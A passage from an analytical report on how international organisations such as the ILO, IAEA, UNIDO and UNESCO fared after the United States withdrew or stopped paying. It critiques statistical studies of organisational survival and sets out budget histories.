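The result also depends on how the exits are dated. When they used the year in which the exit took effect, usually a year or so after the announcement, the estimated risk was still higher but the increase was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the danger comes from the prospect of lost support, and that the remaining members have adapted by the time the founder leaves. This is possible, but there were only 74 exits by founders, and by the same arithmetic as before, the fivefold estimate is probably based on two or three deaths. Moving the dates by a year could easily put one of those deaths outside the period under study.

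### A coefficient of minus 37

Taken literally, a coefficient of −36.989 means that the exit of an economically powerful member divides an organisation's yearly risk of ending by about 12 quadrillion, which is a larger effect than any real cause could have. A coefficient of this size usually appears when no organisation in the group, here those that lost such a member, ended during the period the model covers.

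To see why, suppose that powerful members left five of the 100 organisations in the earlier example. The chance that the one that dies is among the other 95 is 95/(5*r* + 95), which is 95% if exits have no effect, 99.5% if they cut the risk to a tenth, and closer still to 100% as *r* approaches zero. If this happens at every death in the data, a smaller *r* always fits a little better. The software keeps lowering *r* until the improvements are too small to register, so the value at which it stops has no meaning. The small standard error does not make the estimate reliable, because the usual way of calculating it also fails in this situation.

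Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the estimate to the small number of organisations that eventually died, five of the 51 that lost a powerful member. But deaths within the one-year period would have produced an ordinary coefficient, and the deaths they date came well after the exits. For example, the bauxite association died six years after Australia announced its departure, and the Afro-Malagasy organisation seven years after its last recorded exit. This suggests, though the paper does not say so, that no organisation died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit.

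The data include 100 exits by powerful states, and no deaths occurred in the year after them. At a yearly risk of 0.7%, one would expect 0.7 deaths in that year, and none at all about half the time. The paper's claim that such exits help an organisation survive thus rests on an outcome that is about as likely as not to occur by chance. The result is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis uses effective dates, though the estimate remains negative.

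The founder and powerful-member results cannot both apply straightforwardly to the United States, a powerful state that helped found many of the organisations it has left. An American exit would multiply the risk by five on one estimate and remove it on the other. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated the two effects in separate models, so their results do not show what happens when a powerful founder leaves.

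The paper counts a state as powerful if its economy is in the top fifth by size or among the three largest in the organisation, so a powerful member may not be a large funder. In an organisation with 190 members, the top fifth is 38 countries. If that organisation used the current UN scale of dues, the United States, China and Japan would pay about 49%, so the other 35 could pay at most about 1.5% each on average. For most of the 38, one state's exit would cost the organisation little money. In a body with five members, at least three count as powerful even if all of them are poor.

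### Counting the survivors

Of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left, 44 survived and at least five, or about 10%, died. The paper does not report what happened to the other two.

The lower death rate among the 51 organisations, 10% compared with a quarter of all organisations, does not show that losing a powerful member is harmless or even beneficial. An organisation has to survive for some time before a powerful state can join, become unhappy and leave. Those that die young seldom last long enough for this to happen, so the 51 were already more likely than average to survive.

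Most international organisations that end do so for reasons unrelated to withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that a member had previously withdrawn from only 7% of the organisations that ended. They also found that 13% of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organisation's end, though often many years later and for other reasons.

The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and according to the paper none of them died. This rules out a very high death rate, but not a rate of one in five. If each exit had a 22% chance of leading to an organisation's death, a run of 12 without a death would still happen about 5% of the time.

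The paper also contradicts itself on this point. Its table of what happened after powerful members left lists the American exit from the International Tin Council in 1982 under death. According to a note, the underlying dataset gives a year of death for the council but omits its final year or years, and one other organisation has the same gap. Two organisations are also missing from the 51, but the paper does not connect them with these two. If the tin council counts as one death among the 12, the data are consistent with a true death rate of up to about a third.

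### States that come back

The departing state later rejoined after 40% of all withdrawals, and after 49% of those involving a powerful state. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations it had left, including the police organisation INTERPOL after eight years and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea after about half a century.

Some states return after winning reforms, and others because their own politics have changed. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, when other African states were trying to take away its vote because of apartheid. It rejoined in 1993, as apartheid was ending, without the organisation needing to reform.

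Permanent exits seem more dangerous to an organisation than temporary ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that exits without a return were associated with a higher risk of the organisation ending, though this result was only borderline significant, while exits with a return were associated with a lower risk. Part of this difference is automatic, because a state can't rejoin an organisation that has ended. If an organisation closes soon after a member leaves, that exit is counted as having no return, even if the member would have come back in five years.

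When the largest funder later returns, it is also harder to show that the organisation coped without it. The organisation may have survived a gap of a few years by using its reserves, or because everyone expected the funder back. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, is a harder test because the United States took away a quarter of its budget and did not return.

### Tin and bauxite

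Three of the organisations that ended after a powerful member withdrew covered metals or their ores. Such bodies try to keep prices high or stable, or to coordinate producers, so a member's market share can matter more than its dues.

Governments set up the International Tin Council in the 1950s to stabilise the price of tin. In the early 1980s new technology reduced demand, and producers outside the council sold more. The council's treaty expired in 1982 and the members had to negotiate another. The United States and Brazil did not sign the new treaty, so their membership ended automatically. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it ended in 1990. American membership might have helped it a little, but could not have restored demand for tin or controlled the outside producers.

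Australia's withdrawal from the International Bauxite Association looks more like a cause of the organisation's end. Bauxite-producing countries founded the association in 1974, and Australia, which mined 30% of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date the association's end to 1997, although a US Bureau of Mines yearbook published in 1994 already mentions a decision to dissolve it. According to the yearbook, the reasons were the loss of several important members and growing money problems. Other members could perhaps have replaced Australia's dues, but not its bauxite production.

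A third body, the Association of Tin Producing Countries, lost Indonesia in 1997 and ended in 2001, according to *Death of international organizations*.

An organisation can survive the departure of a member with a large market share. In 1986 the United States, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports, considered leaving the International Coffee Organization, and observers said the body could not work properly without it. The United States stayed then but announced its exit in 1993. The organisation survived, and the United States rejoined in 2005.

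### Decay after American exits

Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) found worse outcomes in *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, which examined 110 cases since the Second World War in which the United States ended its support for an international organisation or agreement. Other states' support remained stable in 32 cases (29%), the institution survived but decayed in 62 (56%), and it failed in 16 (about 15%).

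The United Nations Population Fund is one of the stable cases. When the first Trump administration stopped all American contributions, other members stayed and gave more. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, is a case of decay. Other governments followed the United States in stopping payments, and the agency had to cut its services. The Arms Trade Treaty also decayed, as the remaining members became less willing to keep to its rules.

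Heinkelmann-Wild considers the institutions remarkably resilient because 85% of them survived, but seven in ten either decayed or failed. He classes a case as stable if other states kept up their support, even if the organisation did not recover all the money it lost. He also does not compare his 110 cases with similar institutions that the United States did not leave. Some of the 62 that decayed would probably have done so anyway, so American exits probably caused decay in fewer than 56% of cases.

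### Why the two pictures differ

The two studies' failure rates are closer than they seem. At least 10% of the organisations that a powerful member left died, and about 15% of the institutions in Heinkelmann-Wild's study failed. The American record of no deaths in 12 exits is also consistent with his figure, because if each exit carried a 15% risk, 12 exits would pass without a death about one time in seven.

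The studies differ mainly in how they classify the organisations that survived. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put them all in one group, while Heinkelmann-Wild separates those that kept their support from those that decayed. About two-thirds of his survivors decayed. UNRWA shows why the distinction matters. Debre and Dijkstra cite it as an agency that kept working after the American cut of 2018 by persuading other governments to pledge more, while Heinkelmann-Wild cites it as a case of decay, and these descriptions can both be true.

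The studies also cover different institutions and events. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only organisations that states created directly and that have a secretariat. Heinkelmann-Wild also includes agreements, and both failures he describes are agreements: the nuclear deal with Iran, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Russia announced its departure from Open Skies after the United States left, and without those two countries the treaty had no purpose. It did not fail for lack of money, so its failure is weak evidence about what happens to an organisation that loses its largest funder.

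Only Heinkelmann-Wild counts cases in which the United States stopped paying without leaving, such as the cut to UNRWA; von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave them out. His list in *ExitUS Dataset* includes any end to American participation or commitment, and he puts the total at more than 160 cases.

Heinkelmann-Wild's figures are the more useful guide for an organisation that expects to lose its largest funder, because they concern the state that usually pays the most, include cuts in funding, and give some indication of the survivors' condition. But neither study records what share of the budget the departing state paid, so neither can show whether losing 40% of income is more dangerous than losing 10%, or at what point the danger becomes serious.

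Past exits may also be unrepresentative of future ones. Heinkelmann-Wild found that the United States, even in Trump's first term, tended to leave institutions whose decisions it could neither shape nor block. Where it had influence, it usually stayed and demanded reforms, and one source of that influence was an institution's heavy dependence on American money. If so, the institutions most dependent on American money are under-represented among those it left (UNIDO is an exception), and the survival rates in both studies probably overstate their chances of survival.

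## Case histories of the ILO, the atomic energy agency and UNIDO

Case histories can show what share of its budget an organisation lost, which the large studies leave out. Three UN-system agencies are fairly easy to compare because the United States paid about a quarter of each one's budget. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, was without US participation from November 1977 to February 1980. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, was without US participation for about five months in 1982–83. The United States left UNIDO, which helps poorer countries build industry, at the end of 1996 and has not rejoined.

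### The quarrel at the ILO

Each ILO member sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes independently. The US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, backed the American employers' and workers' delegates, so both groups had unusual influence over American policy towards the ILO.

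*The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) traces the American quarrel with the ILO to 1970, when a new Director-General appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his assistants. Congress held back half of that year's dues, about $3.8 million, though the United States later paid. In 1974 the ILO's conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and for violating trade union rights, although no expert body had examined the charges. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the American and Israeli delegations walked out.

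In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, gave the ILO the required two years' notice of US withdrawal. In his letter he complained that many employers' and workers' delegates took orders from their governments, and that the ILO's conference criticised human rights violations selectively, condemned countries without due process and spent too much time on political disputes.

Beigbeder doubts that these complaints fully explain the exit. For decades the United States had accepted delegates who were not independent, and it stayed in UNESCO and the World Health Organization, which had also condemned Israel. He points instead to domestic politics, above all to the AFL-CIO and its president, George Meany. Williams (2020), in *The Will to Develop Isn’t Enough*, found support for this in the archives. Kissinger told the UN Secretary-General in September 1975 that Congress would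 not fund a labour organisation "when our own labor people oppose it". In October 1977 President Carter's Secretary of State and national security adviser argued for staying, but Carter sided with the unions and the Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to leave.

Washington also meant the notice to extract reforms. One American planning paper described it as "a club to pressure the ILO". At the June 1977 conference, Western governments lost two votes that mattered to the United States. A proposal to screen out political resolutions won 134 votes to two but failed for lack of a quorum, because 219 delegates abstained. A report that criticised the Soviet Union and other members for breaking labour standards failed in the same way, with 137 votes in favour, none against and 197 abstentions.

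The nine governments of the European Communities then tried to keep the United States in the ILO. Tindemans (1977) wrote to Carter on their behalf in *International Labor Organization Letter to the President from Prime Minister Leo Tindemans*, asking him to extend the notice and offering to work for stronger rules on due process. He warned that reform might be impossible if the United States left. Carter let the notice run out, but said the country was ready to return once the ILO was again true to its principles.

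### How the ILO covered the loss

The ILO had two years' warning of the American withdrawal, but its $169 million budget for 1978–79 still included American dues. Kissinger had written that the United States did not expect to leave, which may have discouraged planning. The withdrawal left a gap of $42.3 million.

A British minister told Parliament in December 1977 that the other members would have to pay a third more to fill the funding gap (Hansard, 1977). He saw no prospect that governments would agree. The earlier formula gives the same increase when a member paying 25% leaves.

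The ILO cut $36.6 million, or 21.7% of its planned spending, and appealed for voluntary contributions to cover the remaining $5.7 million of the deficit. Britain offered its share, nearly $250,000, on condition that it would owe nothing more towards it, according to Hansard (1978). By June 1978, 30 donors had exceeded the target by $1 million, and Iraq and Japan had each pledged $1 million. The donors replaced about 16% of the lost dues.

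The ILO abolished 110 posts, about 4% of its staff of 2,618, so much of the saving must have come from elsewhere. It stopped publishing a respected series on labour legislation and nearly all of its material on training, postponed meetings and reduced its regional services. The dollar's fall against the Swiss franc added to the financial trouble caused by the American withdrawal. Because of that fall, the ILO needed another $22.5 million to maintain the real value of its budget, a sum equal to more than half of the missing American dues.

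The ILO lost more jobs in 2025, when the United States cut funding without leaving. It shed about 225 that year, and an internal document considered abolishing up to 295 more posts if the 2026–27 budget had to shrink by a fifth, as Le Poidevin (2025) reported for Reuters. (It is a larger organisation now, with a two-year budget of $930 million.)

In 1978 many people expected the ILO to fare worse than it did. Moonman (1978), in *Death of the ILO*, found delegates in Geneva dispirited and fear within the organisation that other countries would follow the United States out. Some observers thought Israel and several Western countries might set up a rival body under American leadership, but this did not happen. Beigbeder found no evidence that the Soviet Union, the next-largest payer with 13% of the dues, had gained undue influence. The ILO thus got through the exit mostly by doing less, without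 any one country taking over the American role.

### Why the United States returned to the ILO

At the June 1978 conference, Arab governments again proposed a resolution condemning Israel. This time Western delegates and some others abstained, and the resolution failed for lack of a quorum, as the Western proposals had a year earlier. Beigbeder thinks the American exit contributed to this result, because several governments had grown tired of political disputes. The conference rejected another such resolution in June 1979, and an ILO spokesman said this rejection had helped prepare the American return, according to JTA's *U.S. Rejoins the ILO*.

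In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, Carter (1980) said that the members had met his main complaints. They had strengthened the independence of employers' and workers' delegates, opened investigations into human rights violations in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and reinforced due process. He added that the AFL-CIO and the American employers' organisation supported the decision to rejoin.

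These concessions were mostly changes in how members voted and applied existing rules, so they cost the other governments little money. They also show that the Europeans had been too pessimistic about reform without the United States.

The timing suggests that the concessions mattered, but the AFL-CIO had also changed its leader. Meany retired in November 1979, three months before the return. His successor, Lane Kirkland, had argued for withdrawal in 1977, so the change may not have made the federation more sympathetic to the ILO. The return depended on the unions as well as on events in Geneva.

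The United States resumed paying 25% of the ILO's budget, according to GAO's *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984). Williams argues that the US exit and return renewed American control over the ILO and led to gradual budget cuts.

### Five months away from the IAEA

Israel bombed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. The IAEA was responsible for inspecting the site, and many of its members saw the bombing as an attack on the inspection system too. In September 1982 the agency's General Conference narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, the documents that entitle delegates to take part. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and withheld funds while it reviewed its policy.

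The United States resumed participation in February 1983, after the Director General, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel was still a full member. This was an even smaller concession than those at the ILO, because it required no new rules and no change to the agency's work.

American officials also had a strong reason to want the agency to function, because its inspectors could visit nuclear plants in countries that would have been reluctant to admit inspectors sent by Washington. A long American absence would have weakened a system that served US policy on nuclear weapons.

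The episode is poor evidence of how an agency copes without its largest funder. Five months is less than a budget year, so the IAEA could wait for the money, and other governments had little reason to replace it. The United States also remained a member throughout.

### UNIDO after 1995

The American complaints about UNIDO concerned the agency itself, not its treatment of another country. When the United States announced its exit in December 1995, it called UNIDO ineffective, bureaucratic and overstaffed, according to Down To Earth. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the United States also argued that UNIDO's work overlapped with that of other organisations.

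The complaint about overstaffing was at least partly out of date. UNIDO's members had agreed on reform in 1993, as the developing countries and China pointed out in a statement regretting the American decision (SUNS, *UNIDO*, 1995). By February 1996 the staff had fallen from more than 1,200 to 750 (Raghavan, 1996). Much of UNIDO's contraction therefore came before the United States left. Fear of losing donors may have driven some of it, since other governments were already leaving or considering it.

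A financial report posted by UNIDO (2006) shows that the agency made further cuts for 1996–97, reducing its established posts from 797 to 678 and its available budget by $22.7 million, or 12.6%. The United States left halfway through that two-year period, so its missing dues came to a quarter of one year's budget, or 12.5% of the two-year total. UNIDO thus seems to have cut about as much as it lost, without counting on other members to replace the dues.

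The members then demanded a 20% budget cut for 1998–99, which required another programme to reduce staff. According to a UNIDO document, a new Director-General introduced strict cash controls, partly to limit the cost of the programme. In the agency's annual report for 1997, he wrote that the previous reforms, which were supposed to make UNIDO more effective, seemed less concerned with the needs of industrial development than "with budget and staff reduction".

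The reforms helped to keep other funders. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Britain and Germany decided to stay because of them, and that Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra voluntary contributions. An encyclopedia entry, *The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO)*, instead says that Germany and Britain withdrew in late 1996 and later rejoined. The two accounts are compatible if both governments gave notice in 1996 and cancelled it before it took effect. The American notice ran for about a year, so the British and German notices would probably have run until the end of 1997.

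UNIDO was the leading candidate for closure in the UN system until Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed its specialised role in July 1997, according to Business Standard's *A New Start, New Mandate For Unido*.

The reforms did not bring back the United States, despite a later Director-General's efforts, and they did not permanently stop other funders from leaving. Canada had already left in 1993, and Australia followed in 1997. Britain left in 2012, France in 2014 and Denmark, which had pledged extra money in the 1990s, in 2016. Total membership is a poor measure of this trouble, since it rose from 150 in 1987 to 171 in 2003 because many new states joined after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

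Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that China greatly increased its contributions as Western governments left UNIDO or stopped paying. He said China used the resulting influence to obtain UN approval for its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure investment abroad, until UNIDO's German leadership recently pushed back. At the ILO, by contrast, the United States returned before another large payer could establish itself.

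### Concessions or need

The three histories allow a rough test of two explanations for a funder's return: that the remaining members resolved its complaints, and that it needed the agency's work.

| Agency | Expected if concessions bring the funder back | Expected if need brings it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Return after members change how they vote | Unclear, since the United States managed without it | Return after 27 months |
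| IAEA | Return after the agency confirms Israel's membership | Quick return | Return after about five months |
| UNIDO | Return after staff cuts and restructuring | No return | No return |

Concessions explain the outcomes at the ILO and the IAEA well, but not at UNIDO, which changed more than either. The cases better fit a narrower explanation, in which a concession works only if it answers the funder's complaint. Members of the ILO could reject a resolution against Israel, and the IAEA could confirm that Israel belonged. UNIDO could become smaller and more efficient, but it would still overlap with other organisations unless it gave up some of its work or closed. The weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to devise once the outcomes are known.

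If reform persuaded Britain and Germany to stay in UNIDO, it may be easier to keep a funder that is still deciding than to recover one that has left. But the European offer to the United States in 1977 failed even though it came before the ILO exit took effect. That offer promised future work on the rules, whereas UNIDO had already made painful cuts, which a government that doubts an organisation's willingness to reform has more reason to trust.

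How much the United States needed each organisation explains the different outcomes at the IAEA and UNIDO. It relied on nuclear inspections, but it had its own foreign aid programmes and could support industry in poorer countries without UNIDO. This explanation fits the ILO less well. American unions valued the ILO as a forum for criticising Soviet labour practices, but they had been willing to give that up in 1977. Carter's stated reasons for returning also concerned the ILO's conduct more than any harm the United States had suffered by being away.

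A third explanation is domestic support. The AFL-CIO pressed for the exit from the ILO and later endorsed the return. UNIDO worked mainly for industries in other countries, so few American organisations had much reason to campaign for it. This may be why reforms that satisfied British and German officials did not sway American ones, though the same facts fit the explanation based on need.

Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right. An explanation that predicted "return" or "no return" at random would still fit all three one time in eight. With eight unrelated explanations of that kind, the chance that at least one would fit every case is about two in three. The agencies also differ in other ways that might matter, including the length of the absence and its timing. During the Cold War, the United States had a reason to return because its absence might have benefited the Soviet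 Union, but that reason had gone by 1996.

The cases are useful mainly as counterexamples. UNIDO's deep reforms did not bring its funder back, so reform does not guarantee a funder's return. The ILO lost a quarter of its dues and replaced only a small part of them, but it was still operating when its funder came back. Because all three agencies survived, they cannot show why some organisations survive such a loss and others close.

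## Case history of UNESCO from 1984 to 2026

UNESCO has lost American support several times, so the effects can be compared within one organisation. The United States left at the end of 1984 and came back in 2003. It stopped paying in 2011, left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third exit takes effect at the end of 2026. UNESCO's purpose stayed much the same throughout, so changes in purpose can't explain why some losses did more damage than others.

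### Nineteen years without the United States

The Reagan administration complained that UNESCO leaned towards the Soviet Union, as The Independent (Uganda) recounts, and that it was badly run. The Heritage Foundation's *An Insider Looks at UNESCO's Problems* supported the second complaint with a letter by Peter Lengyel, a long-serving UNESCO official. Although the foundation is a conservative think tank and was critical of UNESCO, Lengyel wrote only about management. Britain left a year after the United States.

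The American share of UN dues was 25% at the time, and Britain's exit added to the loss.

UNESCO was short of money for years. In February 1992 Reuters' *UNESCO Cutbacks Told* called it "cash-strapped" and reported that it was cutting at least 50 jobs in its public information and publications departments. UNESCO presented the cuts as an efficiency drive. They came seven years after the United States left, so the withdrawals of member states may have been only one of the causes.

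The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003, after the organisation had carried out reforms, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025). This return loosely resembles the American return to the ILO. But the complaint about Soviet influence no longer applied once the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the United States stayed away for another 12 years.

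### The payments stop in 2011

In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine as a full member, and US law obliged the Obama administration to stop paying its contributions. Israel stopped too. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, puts the loss at about 22% of the regular budget, nearly all of it from the US.

Near the end of 2011, UNESCO lost about $75 million of that year's funding. It then had to cut about $188 million, or 29%, from its $653 million budget for 2012–13. The missing American dues account for only $144 million of this cut (22% of $653 million). The other $44 million probably went towards covering the 2011 shortfall. UNESCO reduced its staff, postponed or cancelled activities, and asked governments and other partners for voluntary contributions to keep its core work going.

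UNESCO's official budget did not reflect the missing US payments. The United States was still a member and owed its dues, so UNESCO budgeted as if it would receive them, as Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt note in their study of the crisis. The approved budget stayed at $653 million until 2015 and then rose to $667 million.

Voluntary contributions helped for a while, rising from $463 million in the 2010–11 budget to $541 million in 2012–13. They then fell below their pre-crisis level, to $402 million and $392 million in the next two budgets. For about six years, no other source made up for the lost American money, and UNESCO reduced its activities.

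Despite the size of the loss, attempts to reform UNESCO between 2011 and 2013 failed or stayed limited. Eckhard and colleagues, drawing partly on interviews with UNESCO and national officials, found that the secretariat and the member states both made major efforts but did not act together or at the same time. They conclude that reform needs both sides to recognise the crisis at the same moment and coordinate their response. This is plausible, although a single case can't show that better timing would have been enough.

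*Managing Money and Discord in the UN* (Patz and Goetz, 2019) found that UNESCO went on preparing its budgets by the usual routines, even though it needed drastic cuts. Staff kept the organisation running through these routines, but they had little influence over what the money was for and could not reshape UNESCO to fit its smaller income. Their role was more modest than the theory of secretariat self-interest suggests.

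UNESCO experienced what this report earlier called decay. *Unesco at 70* (Noce, 2015) described it as "hamstrung by budget collapse", and experts later warned in a Devex article that it was becoming irrelevant in education, its main field, because of funding cuts, politics and competition from other organisations.

### An exit that cost no money

The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and the withdrawal took effect at the end of 2018. According to Euronews, the administration cited bias against Israel, a failure to reform and the build-up of unpaid American dues. UNESCO lost no income from the exit because the United States had paid no dues since 2011. The exit also stopped the American debt from growing.

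After the United States left, UNESCO removed the US share from its official budget, which fell from $667 million in 2016–17 to $535 million in 2020–21. Anyone who read only the approved budgets would date the collapse in funding to about 2019, about seven years after the worst cuts. A statistical study that dates the shock from the US exit would make the same mistake.

UNESCO had more success with reform in these years than in 2011–13, at least on procedure. Audrey Azoulay became Director-General in 2017 and reorganised the secretariat, putting finance, personnel and other support services under one department. The General Conference, where all members meet, accepted 131 of 134 proposals for changing how members govern the organisation. Standard reports and better access to documents followed. But by 2021 several of the harder changes, such as sorting out overlapping responsibilities, were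 incomplete. In 2025 Goitsemang still found no electronic system for checking whether the secretariat had carried out the Executive Board's decisions. (The Board consists of 58 member states and supervises UNESCO between General Conferences.)

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 and agreed to settle about $619 million of arrears, according to Euronews. Goitsemang gives $611.8 million. Palestine, whose membership had led the United States to stop paying in 2011, was still a member. Euronews reports that the Biden administration rejoined to counter China, which had become the largest contributor while the United States was away.

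The United States returned to UNESCO without a concession that answered its complaint, because a rival seemed to be gaining from its absence. This complicates the lesson of the ILO, the IAEA and UNIDO, where such a concession seemed to work. But in July 2025 the second Trump administration announced another exit, again objecting to Palestine's admission, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*.

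### From 22% to 8%

Azoulay said in July 2025 that American money now made up 8% of UNESCO's budget, compared with 40% at some other UN bodies, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO, Azoulay*. The 8% is a share of all UNESCO's resources, so it is not directly comparable with the 22% of 2011, which is a share of dues. The United States was still paying 22% of dues in 2025.

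By Goitsemang's budget figures, American dues fell from about 13% of UNESCO's total resources in 2010–11 to 8% in 2024–25. In the 2024–25 budget, the American share was 22% of $685 million in dues, or $151 million. Total resources, including voluntary contributions and UNESCO's own revenue, were $1,888 million. In 2010–11, American dues were $144 million out of $1,116 million, but that total leaves out UNESCO's own revenue, so the true share was probably a little below 13%.

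The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and come from approved budgets, not cash received. The third column subtracts 22% from each budget that included expected American dues.

| Two-year budget | Dues from all members | Dues from members other than the US | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 653 | 509 | 463 |
| 2012–13 | 653 | 509 | 541 |
| 2014–15 | 653 | 509 | 402 |
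| 2016–17 | 667 | 520 | 392 |
| 2020–21 | 535 | 535 | 768 |
| 2022–23 | 535 | 535 | 886 |
| 2024–25 | 685 | 535 | 1,090 |

Other members' dues filled almost none of the gap. They rose by 5% between 2010–11 and 2020–21 and then stopped rising, while prices rose much more. When the United States returned, the members added its 22% to what they were already paying.

Nearly all of the replacement funding came from voluntary contributions, which grew mostly after 2017, long after the money was first needed. The two-year budget's plan for $1,090 million in such contributions may also be optimistic, since the record $496 million that UNESCO raised in 2024 is somewhat less than half of that amount.

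China's larger share of the dues did not increase UNESCO's income, because it only meant smaller shares for other members. China's share of UN dues has risen with its economy, and each remaining member's share of UNESCO's dues went up when the United States left. China could therefore become the largest payer without offering to pay more. Goitsemang puts its share of the dues at 19%. Leadership transition theory predicts that a new leader will choose to step in, but China's larger share of the dues resulted from the formula used to set them.

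### What the new money can pay for

Donors have tightly earmarked about 85% of the $1,090 million in voluntary contributions. The remaining $163 million or so, together with the dues, gives UNESCO's members and managers roughly $850 million that they can direct fairly freely. The American exit removes about 18% of this flexible money, compared with 8% of UNESCO's total resources.

Managers told Goitsemang that donors' money now pays for staff and statutory work that dues should cover. This keeps offices open, but a donor who loses interest in one project can also endanger work that all the members agreed on. Nearly half of UNESCO's personnel are consultants or on service contracts. Among its field representatives, 73% reported competing with other UN bodies for funds. Goitsemang warns that UNESCO could become a "project factory" in which donors' preferences displace shared goals.

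One argument for the new arrangement is that many donors are unlikely to withdraw at the same time, whereas in 2011 one government's decision removed more than a fifth of the regular budget. Donors also tend to pay for what they value, and programmes with a clear purpose, such as World Heritage, raise money more easily than others.

On balance, UNESCO became less vulnerable to the loss of American dues by becoming more dependent on earmarked gifts. Its planned resources grew by about 70% between 2010–11 and 2024–25, before adjusting for inflation. But the regular budget, which pays for work that members want and no donor chooses to fund, shrank after adjusting for inflation.

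### The budget for 2026 and 2027

UNESCO had more warning this time than in 2011. Azoulay said that the exit was expected and that she had no plans for layoffs. The notice also came before the General Conference had to settle the 2026–27 budget. Even so, Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* describes the budget as a key point of contention at the Board's October 2025 meeting, where many speakers wanted to move money from administration to programmes.

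In November 2025 the General Conference approved a regular budget of $610.0 million, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027 (43 C/5 Rev.)* (2026). Members owe $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027, a drop of 22%, which is exactly the American share. A second country is also leaving, but its dues must be very small. The remaining members chose to do without the money, as they had after 2018.

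UNESCO also planned for the United States not to pay its final dues. In that case it will spend $534.6 million in 2026–27, the same in nominal dollars as its regular budget for 2020–21 and 22% less than the one for 2024–25. UNESCO had no such plan in 2011, when the United States stopped paying its dues.

UNESCO drew a modest amount of emergency money from its own accounts. The General Conference added a one-off $31 million, made up of $23 million left over in an account for management costs and $8 million that the two departing members had advanced to the working capital fund. It also released an advance of $100 million to cover four months of salaries and fixed costs, as the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027* explains. The Executive Board was to approve the detailed budget in April 2026, which the General Conference normally does. Until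 then UNESCO could advertise jobs but not appoint anyone.

The commission that published these figures is the part of UNESCO that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings, and it receives 3% of the regular budget. If the United States does not pay, the commission's allocation falls 23%, from $21.1 million in 2024–25 to $16.3 million. The commission planned to keep all 34.5 of its posts, although 8.5 were vacant early in 2026. Staff costs therefore barely change, and almost the whole cut falls on activities, whose budget drops 57%, from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. The allocation for warning systems drops 59%.

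The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission asked for $1.5 million of the one-off money and got $500,000. It expects this to bring the number of coastal communities certified as ready for a tsunami to 194 by the end of 2027, instead of 180. Voluntary contributions are unlikely to make up the difference, because even before the American notice the commission expected them to be 18.7% lower than in the previous two years. The commission is too small to represent UNESCO as a whole, but its case shows that an organisation can keep its posts and still lose more than half the money its staff need for their work.

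The US exit may also lower China's dues. China's 20% share of the 2026 dues is about $69 million. If UNESCO recalculates the UN scale for its own membership and keeps the 22% ceiling, China will owe 22% of $267.3 million in 2027, or about $59 million. The other members would have to cover the $10 million difference, raising their combined dues by about 5%. The ceiling would then keep China, the next-richest member, from taking over the US share.

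Khaled El-Enany, the new Director-General, is restructuring the organisation under a programme called UNESCO80, which includes merging the science departments. The *EU Statement on the UNESCO80 Roadmap* (2026) welcomed the merger as a way to remove duplication and reduce costs. In September 2026 Egypt's prime minister congratulated El-Enany on getting the plan through, according to Sada El-Balad's *رئيس الوزراء*, though El-Enany is Egyptian, so the praise came from a friendly source. But the Executive Board was still reviewing the reform in October, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam highlights UNESCO’s role in promoting peace, inclusive development* (2026) reported.

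The member states and the secretariat now at least appear to be working on the same reform at the same time, the condition Eckhard and colleagues thought was missing in 2011–13. The budget for 2028–29 will be the first of this period with no American dues in either year. The General Conference is due to adopt it in November 2027, according to the calendar in UNESCO's *Orientation meeting for Executive Board members* (2026).

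## Case histories of three computing and research bodies

UNESCO also helped to found the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics in Rome, which advised governments on computing and later closed. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, and ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, both lost American support and survived. Of all the cases in the record, these three are the most similar to the joint AI laboratories that some people have proposed.

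### The bureau in Rome

The bureau began as a plan to share computers. Around 1950, well-informed people thought the world might need only a handful of the huge machines of the time, according to *UNESCO and Informatics* (2005). A UN committee chaired by Joseph Needham, UNESCO's first head of science, recommended an international computation centre. Governments agreed a convention for the centre in Paris in December 1951, but were slow to ratify it, and the centre started work only in 1961.

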